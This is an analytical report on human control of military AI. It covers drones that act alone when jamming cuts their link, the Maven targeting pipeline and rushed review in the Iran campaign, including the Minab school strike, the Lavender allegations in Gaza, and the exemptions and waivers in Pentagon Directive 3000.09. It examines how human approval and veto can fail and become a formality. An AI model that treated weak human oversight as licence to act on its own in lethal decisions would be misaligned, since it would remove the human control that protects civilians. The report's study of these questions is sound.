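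CSIS's interviews in Ukraine are good evidence for this practice, but the evidence for claims that go further is weaker. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, as finding targets independently, but then says that it "reportedly" has this ability. The paper also lists Ukraine's Saker Scout among AI-enabled systems in use, but a drone can carry AI without attacking anything on its own. A manufacturer confirmed the test near Bakhmut, but it was a single test.

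A drone that flies the last stretch to its target alone is doing something close to what fire-and-forget missiles have done for decades. Scharre doesn't count such missiles as autonomous weapons, because they don't choose what to attack. Some of them, however, start looking for a target only after launch. American pilots use the term "maddog" for firing an air-to-air missile this way, because it goes after the first target it finds. A drone that loses its signal and then searches for something to hit is more like that missile than like one that follows a target the pilot has marked.

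An operator can't veto an attack without a working signal, so the veto is least dependable in the situation that autonomy is meant for. An engineer could program the drone to break off when it loses the signal, but then the enemy could stop every attack by jamming. This is again the choice between approval and veto, because the engineer has to decide whether the drone should attack when jamming has cut off the operator.

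Militaries can instead set limits before launch. The Harpoon anti-ship missile has a mode in which it flies to a chosen point with its seeker off, passing other ships without attacking them, and only then starts to search. A timer can also end the search. For example, if a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres alone, the pilot's decision is 20 seconds old when it hits. If it may search for ten minutes, it can travel 15 kilometres, and whatever it hits may not have been there when the pilot last had a picture. Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a drone could wrongly attack, but they don't help it tell a military lorry from a civilian one inside the area.

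The NATO group ran into the same conflict in 2006. It wanted to ensure that jamming never stopped an aircraft from completing its mission within the rules of engagement, but its example of such a rule was that a human operator must authorise force. An aircraft that loses its signal can satisfy both only if the operator has already authorised force or the mission doesn't require it. There are also ways to protect the signal, and jamming creates a need for autonomy only where they fail. Both armies in Ukraine, for example, fly some drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect, although the cable limits where they can go.

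### The fear of a faster enemy

The next reason for delegation is competition. Adams had expected war to become too fast for people to direct. The Washington Times (2024) reported a similar view from Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He told a government symposium in February 2024 that he no longer thought the military could keep a person involved in every decision an autonomous system makes.

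Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that a force has an advantage if it finds, decides and strikes before its enemy can respond, even if its weapons are no more destructive. She notes that Chinese military writing on "intelligentized warfare" has the same aim, and each side can point to the other as a reason to hurry.

A missile's speed and distance determine how quickly a defence must respond, and once the defence is fast enough, there is no reason to make it faster. A race between two armies has no such stopping point. If two armies each need two minutes to approve a strike, and one cuts its time to one minute, it gains an advantage until the other does the same. Then neither is ahead, and both have half as long to notice a mistake.

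How much a human decision slows an attack also depends on how long the other steps take. If finding a target, planning the attack and bringing a weapon within range take an hour, a 30-second human check adds less than one per cent. If software and faster weapons cut those steps to 30 seconds, the check takes up half the total time. Commanders will therefore feel the strongest pressure to drop the check after they have automated the other steps. Scharre argued in 2016, in a passage that Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes, that for many uses a person could still authorise targets without much delay, because the weapon would do the manoeuvring.

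The fear could also be exaggerated. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much difference AI weapons will make, and that governments may overestimate it because they don't want to invest too little. Watson illustrates her argument with an imagined crisis in the western Pacific rather than a real battle that one side lost because it required human approval. Software that proposes targets seems to have sped up American strikes on Iran in 2026, but people still approved the strikes, so this is evidence only of faster planning.

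### Trust and track records

Singer's last pressure is the trust that people come to place in robots with a good record. But it takes a surprisingly long record to show that a serious error is rare. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. If C-RAM had fired on 100 occasions and never at a friendly aircraft, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as three in 100. Rider's figure of 100 doesn't establish even that limit, because it counts only successful interceptions. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 engagements without such an error. Patriot fired in only 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war. Test ranges can supply more trials, but without most of the confusion that causes the errors.

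A track record also loses value when conditions change. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, had been trained on pictures of the Middle East. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, analysts tried to use it to follow refugee movements there, but it was of little use until they added satellite images of Ukraine, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The weapons also change, with drones getting new sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks, according to RUSI. After each update, it is unclear how much of the old record still applies.

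People still extend their trust to machines despite this. DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, from a US defence information centre, attributes the Patriot shootdowns to excess trust that in effect turned a system with a human in the loop into an autonomous one. That explanation fits the Tornado shootdown much better than the F/A-18 one, in which the director ordered a launch without realising it. But an army can move from human approval to autonomy in this way without changing its rules.

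### Why commanders hold back

Speed, numbers, jamming, competition and trust all give armies reasons to let machines act first, but doing so also has drawbacks, so armies have handed over far less than they otherwise would have. Some of these drawbacks are moral and legal, but many are purely military.

**Friendly fire** is the oldest risk. Germany introduced torpedoes that homed in on the sound of ships in 1943. Within months, Scharre writes, two U-boats were lost when their own torpedoes circled back towards the noise of their propellers. The navy responded by keeping the homing device off for the first 400 metres, and crews learned to dive and go silent after firing. These measures made a torpedo less likely to home in on the submarine that fired it, but they gave no one a veto once it was running.

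A human pause helps only if better information arrives during it. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank, argues that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case should have paused, because nobody expected an anti-radiation missile in that area and either the computer or another source might have corrected the classification. Defense.info's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames a friendly-fire incident in Kuwait during the 2026 war with Iran on air defences that didn't share their radar tracks in real time, rather than on the operators. If that is right, connecting the air-defence computers would have protected the aircrew better than giving operators more authority over the computers.

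Machines are also **hard to predict**, and they become harder to predict as they do more. The NATO group called this trade-off "inexorable". Robert Epstein, a psychologist whom Singer interviewed, thought it put the military in a bind. The military wants a robot that can learn and react but isn't too creative, and he doubted that anybody could limit a really capable one. A machine that is too predictable is also a problem, because the enemy can learn to fool it. The Allies fooled the German torpedoes by towing a noisy decoy behind their ships. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes a modern case where researchers put tape on a stop sign and an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. A person would rarely make that mistake, which is a good reason to keep one involved, provided she sees the sign itself and not just the computer's label.

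Another worry is escalation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an armed robot on a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. This is a serious objection to the return-fire exception that Singer's sources readily accepted. Shooting back quickly may save lives during a battle, but it may start one on a tense border. Watson makes the same point on a larger scale. When leaders on both sides believe that delay could be fatal, each side has a reason to strike before it is sure what the other is doing, and faster systems leave less time to find out.

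Finally, commanders want **control over their own forces**, partly to conserve ammunition. Defense.info reports that batteries in the Iran war sometimes fired at the same threat, which used up interceptors faster than industry could replace them. An automatic battery may defend itself well but still waste missiles that the commander needs elsewhere. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, thinks the Pentagon focuses too much on what an operator can do after switching a weapon on, and should define the human judgment it expects throughout an engagement. A commander who decides where a weapon may operate and what it may target has some control even if nobody can stop an individual shot.

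Senior officers have disliked the idea of robotic war for less practical reasons too. Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, whom the NATO group quotes, thought soldiers would lose the "emotional connectivity with the battlespace" that they need to win over the local population. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need for a Human in the Loop* reports that Ash Carter, as US defence secretary, was certain the public would insist on human involvement in the use of force. ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) reports that Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said swarms might one day outpace a human but that "right now we don't have the authority" to take the human out. Public promises and policy can keep humans involved for a while, but they are easier to change than the speed of a missile, and four years after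 Pelini spoke, Gainey was talking about pushing the boundaries.

### From missiles to people

The case for letting a machine act first is strongest for a gun that shoots at mortar shells. The gun must fire before the shell lands, the shell is easy to recognise and has nobody inside it, and the people the gun defends can die if it doesn't fire. The case is weaker when any of these conditions is missing.

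RTX advertises its current Phalanx for use against missiles and also against helicopters and fast boats, which carry people. The Army's manual lets the land-based gun detect and engage shells autonomously, but requires short-range air-defence crews to identify every aircraft visually before engaging it. Small drones, like shells, carry nobody, but they may belong to one's own side and their paths are less distinctive than a shell's. Gainey's case for speed applies to a swarm heading for a base, but it is much weaker for a single drone hovering nearby.

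The argument from speed can be extended to returning fire at a sniper, but it is weaker there than for intercepting shells. Singer quotes an officer who pointed out that a robot that aims a laser at whoever is shooting could technically fire a bullet instead. But the main risk of waiting that Singer describes is that the sniper may escape, whereas a shell that nobody intercepts will land. The robot may also locate the source of a shot exactly without detecting who else is in the room.

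Jamming can also be a reason to let machines attack people, and in Ukraine it has been. But it only justifies letting a drone finish an attack that a person has already chosen. To let a drone look for new victims after it loses its signal, an army must also argue that the drone can recognise them. A shortage of operators is an even weaker reason, because armies can save most of the labour by automating movement.

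Competition and trust have no natural limit as reasons to let machines act first. Whatever the weapon, an army can say that the enemy might be faster. Trust should in principle stop where the evidence stops, and the evidence is thin for attacks on people. The NATO group thought machines would find it very difficult to tell fighters from civilians when the fighters deliberately blend in, and concluded that a human should make the final decision to engage. Image recognition has improved enormously since 2006, but better cameras don't settle whether somebody is a lawful target, which often depends on what he is doing and why.

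Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to write this distinction into law. Its proposal would give operators at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but would exempt defensive systems that have to fire immediately, such as C-RAM. Commanders could also waive the five seconds when a mission required it, as long as they notified Congress, and they could cite either jamming or a fast enemy as the reason.

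## Is human approval a real check when software proposes the targets?

Crews defending a base may have only seconds to judge a radar track, while staff planning an attack on a building can take days because the building won't move. Human approval is therefore most likely to be a real check in a planned air campaign, where software proposes targets and nobody fires until a commander agrees.

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 used this arrangement on a very large scale. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces used AI more than in any earlier war. Officials say that people made the lethal decisions. On the first day, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab. Nobody has shown that software chose the school. According to the reports so far, people reviewed out-of-date information several times without correcting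 it, and an approver who looks at the same information can't catch that kind of error.

### A target's path through Maven

Project Maven has grown from an image-recognition programme into a wider set of tools. The main one is the Maven Smart System, whose chief contractor is the data-analysis company Palantir. According to Defense One (2026), the system's three core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage afterwards.

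Suppose a satellite photographs a missile launcher parked behind a warehouse. The system puts the picture on a single map with drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. (Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*) An image-recognition model finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. The system can also check the launcher against military databases of known sites. An analyst then confirms or corrects the label and proposes the launcher as a target.

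Next, the software uses distance, fuel and time to strike to rank the aircraft and missiles that could hit the launcher. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimating civilian harm among the other tasks that AI tools do or help with. Military lawyers advise the commander, who decides whether to attack. Staff can then send the order from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that before Maven, people moved each detection by hand through eight or nine systems.

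Formally, this is advisory mode with several approvals in a row, but the approvals aren't independent. A lawyer who considers whether the strike is lawful has to rely largely on the analyst's word that the object is a launcher, and perhaps on software to estimate how many people are nearby. If the label is wrong, a careful lawyer can reason correctly and still approve the wrong target. The officers of the Vincennes had the same problem with a mistaken F-14 label on a shared screen.

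Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, to classified networks. Claude lets Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language, search documents and get suggested courses of action. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, said that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections by the image-recognition models.

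Reports conflict on whether Claude proposes targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day of the war. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The second account fits better with what CSIS describes, but the two may differ less than they seem to, because if Claude draws an officer's attention to a warehouse and the officer nominates it, people could reasonably disagree about who proposed it. Either way, an officer who reads a summary instead of the documents won't see what the summary left out.

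Claude may not keep this role. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The label requires military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court, while SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply classified networks. The military also wants this technology to do more. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a project built on software agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves.

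### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what CSIS says was possible before Maven. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by 5 March. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the effort nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

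Cooper acknowledged in a video statement that his forces were using AI to sift data. Newswav's *Congress calls for oversight following reports US military is using AI* quotes him as adding that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions." Both men were describing who decides, and their statements could be true even if each decision took ten seconds.

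How long a reviewer can spend on a target depends on staff numbers and tempo:

*time per review = reviewers × hours each works ÷ (targets × reviews per target)*

Suppose three people must review every target and each reviewer does nothing else during a 12-hour shift. The staff numbers below are invented, though the first and last are loosely based on an assessment quoted by CSIS. It found that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

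| Reviewers | Time per review, 100 targets a day | Time per review, 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 200 | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| 2,000 | The whole shift | 8 hours |

A military that increases its targets tenfold and cuts its staff by nine-tenths leaves reviewers with a hundredth of the time for each target. The final decision could be even more rushed. One commander approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten commanders sharing the work would have about 14 minutes per target.

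The figure of 1,000 is a count of strikes, and people may have approved many of them earlier, so it does not show that anybody in Central Command had 86 seconds to review each one. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the United States had compiled a list of Iranian targets over decades, and reviewers would normally look over each one again in the last 24 to 48 hours. Spreading the first day's targets over 48 hours would double every time in the right-hand column. The pace also fell after the first day. Stanley said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed as authentic, that US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, so the second thousand took about three days. He also counted 2,000 munitions for those 2,000 targets, so a base with several buildings may well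 count as several targets that one analyst could check together.

Cooper's predecessor, General Michael Kurilla, said that Central Command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", a claim more worrying than the first-day total. In military usage, dynamic targets are targets that appear too late for normal planning, such as a launcher that has just driven out of a tunnel. If Kurilla meant the word in that sense, reviewers could face a thousand targets in a day without years of files on them.

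Several of the numbers needed to estimate how closely people checked the targets aren't public, including how many people reviewed them, how many commanders could give final approval, how long they took and what share of the targets software had proposed. RUSI's analysts concluded that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear". The most useful missing number is the share of proposals that people rejected. A very low share might mean that the proposals were good or that nobody was really checking them, but a substantial share would be decent evidence that approval was more than a formality.

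### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, on land that was once part of the base. On the morning of 28 February, during lessons, missiles hit the school compound three times. According to Just Security, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room after the first impact and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Iranian state media say at least 168 children were killed, while The Decoder estimates 120. Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, calls the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

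The site had stopped looking like part of a base a decade earlier. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base from 2015 and separate entrances by early 2016, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school also had its own website. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report on the investigators' findings, adds that people reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the entry.

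The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Central Command officers reportedly used outdated data from the old database to produce coordinates for the strike and didn't check them against recent images.

A preliminary Pentagon investigation found in March that the United States was responsible for the Iran school strike and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. A fuller inquiry began the same month, and its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays CNN's report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review and that the inquiry's results were still unreleased.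 Lawmakers demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon publish them, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

#### What part did AI play?

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Officials told The New York Times that a common kind of human mistake, rather than new technology, had probably caused the error. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, also blamed human analysts. Both groups may have wanted to protect a system that the military depends on. But the history of the database supports their account, since an old entry for a fixed site can put a school on a target list without an algorithm.

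AI may still have played a part in the strike. RUSI's analysts, who also attribute the error to people, think AI tools were "almost certainly" involved in tracking, modelling or choosing weapons for this target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics of the wider campaign blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and unnecessary civilian casualties. But Lyngaas, writing while the Pentagon was still investigating the school strike, said AI's role in that error was not yet clear. AI may also have contributed indirectly, because software that makes it practical to hit 1,000 targets in a day also gives reviewers 1,000 targets to check. A smaller opening attack might have left someone time to look at a newer photograph. No public evidence settles whether that happened at Minab.

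Human review clearly failed, but it is less certain how. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it isn't known whether anyone requested it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected profession that had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people to do the work by 2017.

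If reviewers did look at the school in the last two days, they may have had little reason to object. Without a newer photograph, they would have seen a building that the database listed as military, inside a compound also listed as military. More time with that file wouldn't have helped, just as more time studying a false radar track wouldn't have saved the F/A-18 in 2003. This differs from automation bias in the usual sense, because the reviewers seem to have trusted a record made by other people, but a reviewer who trusts whatever is on the screen will make the same mistake whether a person or a program put it there.

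### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation of rushed approval concerns attacks on people in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and the army didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's choice.

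The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources rather than a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules.

These accounts are hard to reconcile. Anonymous officers can exaggerate, and the 20 seconds one man described may not have been typical. But the officers were describing what they did, while the military's reply mostly describes what its rules required. Just Security, discussing over-reliance on AI, cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's output as though a human had made the decision.

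If the officers' account is accurate, the check could hardly have worked. They said the army had tested a sample of Lavender's choices by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held generally, ten of every 100 people marked were marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male would remove any women among those ten but none of the men. The chance of spotting an error, *d* in the invented air-defence example, would be close to zero, even though an officer approved every name. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

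Twenty seconds is also four times the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Such a minimum might help someone who only has to recognise what is on a screen, but it wouldn't help an officer whose orders don't require looking at the evidence.

### Can the same software help people catch errors?

General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a great deal of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Analysts without software could not carefully review everything, so it makes more sense to compare Maven with human review that misses things.

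Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before these tools his people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. That leaves about 22 minutes of analysis in a 12-hour shift. If software halved the gathering, the same analyst would have more than six hours, or 17 times as much. The number of targets could then rise tenfold and each would still get more thought than before. Cukor's percentages are rough, and he has reason to be proud of the project, but the argument that software can allow more thought per target is sound. Whether it does depends on whether commanders use the saved time for checking or for more targets, and CSIS's evidence of Maven's success covers speed, scale and staff savings but includes no error rates.

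Minab is one of the better arguments for using more AI. Albergotti thinks software would probably not have made the analysts' mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or simply searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to examine. But according to Albergotti's account of normal practice, reviewers sent a target for computer comparison only after they had noticed something odd themselves, so the software best suited to finding the new wall would not have been used unless a person was already suspicious.

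An AI tool can also correctly detect an object that people then misjudge. In October 2019, while US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat, who said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and both friends died. Shabibi (2026) recounts the attack in *Maven's dawn* and adds that the US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat, a judgment they would not have had to make without Maven.

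Shabibi also studied Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased, and he saw no evidence that the software had reduced it. His findings are reason to doubt the confident claims about precision, but they aren't good evidence that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and a change in the campaign's pace or rules could have had the same effect.

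Operators may also get little warning when a tool is unreliable. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting system that was right only about 25 per cent of the time while indicating 90 per cent confidence. An analyst who used the confidence score to decide which detections to recheck would have skipped many of the wrong ones. Experiments on deference suggest that plenty of people would rely on the score this way.

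A more accurate targeting process can still kill more civilians by mistake if it runs faster. If two in every 100 approved attacks are wrong, a force that makes 100 attacks a day makes two wrong ones. At 1,000 attacks a day, it would have to cut its error rate to one in 500 to keep the daily number at two. A faster campaign might also be shorter, so a higher daily number doesn't necessarily mean a higher total.

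General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI controlling it. Everything publicly known about Maven puts it on the supporting side. But witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), names five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so nobody was there to explain how Central Command's reviewers work. Still, Minab supports the witnesses'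 general point whatever part AI played, because people had the authority to remove the school from the target list and didn't know that they should.

Outsiders may never be able to measure how well human approval works if the military doesn't record when it uses AI. In February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, then said publicly that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets. According to Airwars, this was the first such statement about particular American strikes. Newswav describes Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in strikes that the US acknowledged making with AI's help. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that when the Pentagon was later asked about civilian deaths in Iraq, it replied that it couldn't determine whether AI had been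 used. Without that information, the military can't calculate how often its officers approved a bad recommendation.

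## Do the rules require a human veto?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each attack, or even to have a chance to veto it. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise hours before a weapon fires. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot goes further than that policy. Most governments at the UN talks want binding limits, but in November 2026 they failed to get a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

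### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon first issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The Department of Defense's updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't define "appropriate". The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot or be able to veto it, because the judgment may come from a commander instead of an operator. An officer could exercise it by switching on an automatic gun in the morning, even if nobody looks at the incoming shell it fires at that afternoon.

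The directive is more specific about what operators must know. The display must clearly show which actions the operator needs to take and which the weapon will take by itself. Operators also need feedback on the weapon's status, clear procedures for switching its functions on and off, and training in its limits under realistic conditions. These requirements might have helped the Patriot director who ordered a launch in 2003 without realising it.

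Some of the directive's wording is softer than it was in 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, annotated the new one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He points out that testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon worked as intended, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. The new version also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while achieving the mission. That is a reasonable standard, because any weapon that fires might hit the wrong target, but it leaves the Pentagon to decide how many unintended attacks are acceptable.

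### Which weapons need senior review?

The directive's main safeguard is a review by senior officials. Some autonomous weapons must pass it twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. Three officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon each time. Whether a weapon is exempt depends on what it attacks, what it defends and whether an operator can stop it.

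| Weapon | Must a person choose the target? | Must a person be able to stop it? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Yes, or a specific group of targets | No | No |
| Supervised, defending a base, ship or vehicle with people in it from an urgent or mass attack by equipment | No | Yes | No |
| Supervised, defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel from equipment | No | Yes | No |
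| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment | No | No | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | No | No | Yes, twice |

Only the second and third rows require that someone be able to stop the weapon, and they require it as a condition for skipping the review. If a military service wants an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop, it can ask the senior officials to approve one.

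The hypothetical battery beside an airfield would not need the review in any of its three modes, because it counts either as semi-autonomous or, with a working off switch, as a supervised weapon defending a base. The Army would have to test the battery and train its crew, but the choice between approval and veto wouldn't by itself require the three officials to review the weapon.

An operator must be able to stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage, and this rule might still protect a friendly aircraft. If the first interceptor could kill the pilot, stopping the second would come too late, so the operator would arguably need to be able to veto the launch or abort the missile in flight. An off switch might be enough for a gun that fires at mortar shells.

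The exemptions for defensive weapons cover attacks on "materiel", the military's word for equipment. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles, which can have people inside, so an attack on materiel can also be an attack on people. For example, if a Patriot battery fired on a crewed Tornado jet after mistaking it for a missile, the rule would count this as defending a base against equipment.

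Scharre also shows that the 2023 version widened the exemptions. The 2012 version exempted a supervised weapon only if people were stationed with it, so that somebody could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Now people can supervise the weapon remotely over a network, and their ability to stop it may depend on that connection. A new exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it doesn't require the attack to be urgent or overwhelming. Singer argued that exceptions to human control tend to spread, and this one, which began as a way to protect people, now also applies to protecting robots.

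Other changes made the review stricter. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. This partly addresses the problem that a good record loses its value after an update, but drones in Ukraine change so fast that it would be hard to get two rounds of senior approval for each substantial change.

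The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The old wording required three officials to request a waiver together, but now any one of four can request it. Scharre calls the waiver an "escape clause". The military is most likely to use it during a war, when commanders are also in the greatest hurry to let machines act first.

Outsiders can't tell how often the review has stopped a weapon. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official wouldn't discuss individual systems. The military may have had no weapon that needed a review, or it may have kept the reviews secret.

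### When a weapon fails or loses contact

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon with no limits on where or how long it operates.

The directive has no separate rule for a weapon that loses contact with its operator. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and requires designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures to an acceptable level. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for tanks for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five. If the drone has passed its reviews, it is apparently allowed to keep searching and attacking for another 25 minutes,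 although nobody can veto anything it does. After 30 minutes it must either stop or ask for instructions, so without a link it must stop.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be unable to choose new targets by themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version drops this requirement, but that may make little difference, because a drone that starts choosing its own targets when the enemy jams it has an autonomous mode. It therefore does not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption and would normally need senior review.

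The closest thing to a general override requirement is the "governable" principle, one of the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates. It commits the department to building AI with the ability "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle doesn't specify that a person must be able to stop each weapon during each attack. A strict reading would rule out an AI-guided missile that nobody can recall, but the Pentagon might satisfy the principle with a missile that aborts by itself, or by withdrawing that model of missile from service after one bad shot.

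### Why the directive leaves out the loop

The directive doesn't contain the phrase "human in the loop", though many officials and commentators believe it requires one. Its drafters left the phrase out on purpose, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz 2025). Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the experiments on automation bias among the public and West Point cadets, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, so he is a good witness to what it was supposed to mean, though he naturally thinks it is a good policy.

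Horowitz separates the decision to use force from the choice of a particular target. He gives four examples, three of them imaginary:

- **Phalanx.** A person normally controls the gun. If more missiles arrive than she can handle, she switches it to automatic. Her judgment, and that of the commander who authorised the gun's use, covers all the shots that follow.
- **A missile with AI targeting.** A pilot launches it where communications don't work. It then searches for a target with its own camera software, and nobody can overrule it.
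- **A robotic combat aircraft.** A commander sends it into a war zone with permission to attack enemy bombers. It finds them and fires on them itself, and the commander remains responsible.
- **A robotic tank.** It would meet so many different situations and targets that Horowitz expects it to need much more human oversight and narrower missions.

Only Phalanx gives the operator an obvious way to intervene after the machine starts selecting targets. Horowitz finds enough human judgment in all of the first three, even though no one approves the particular target.

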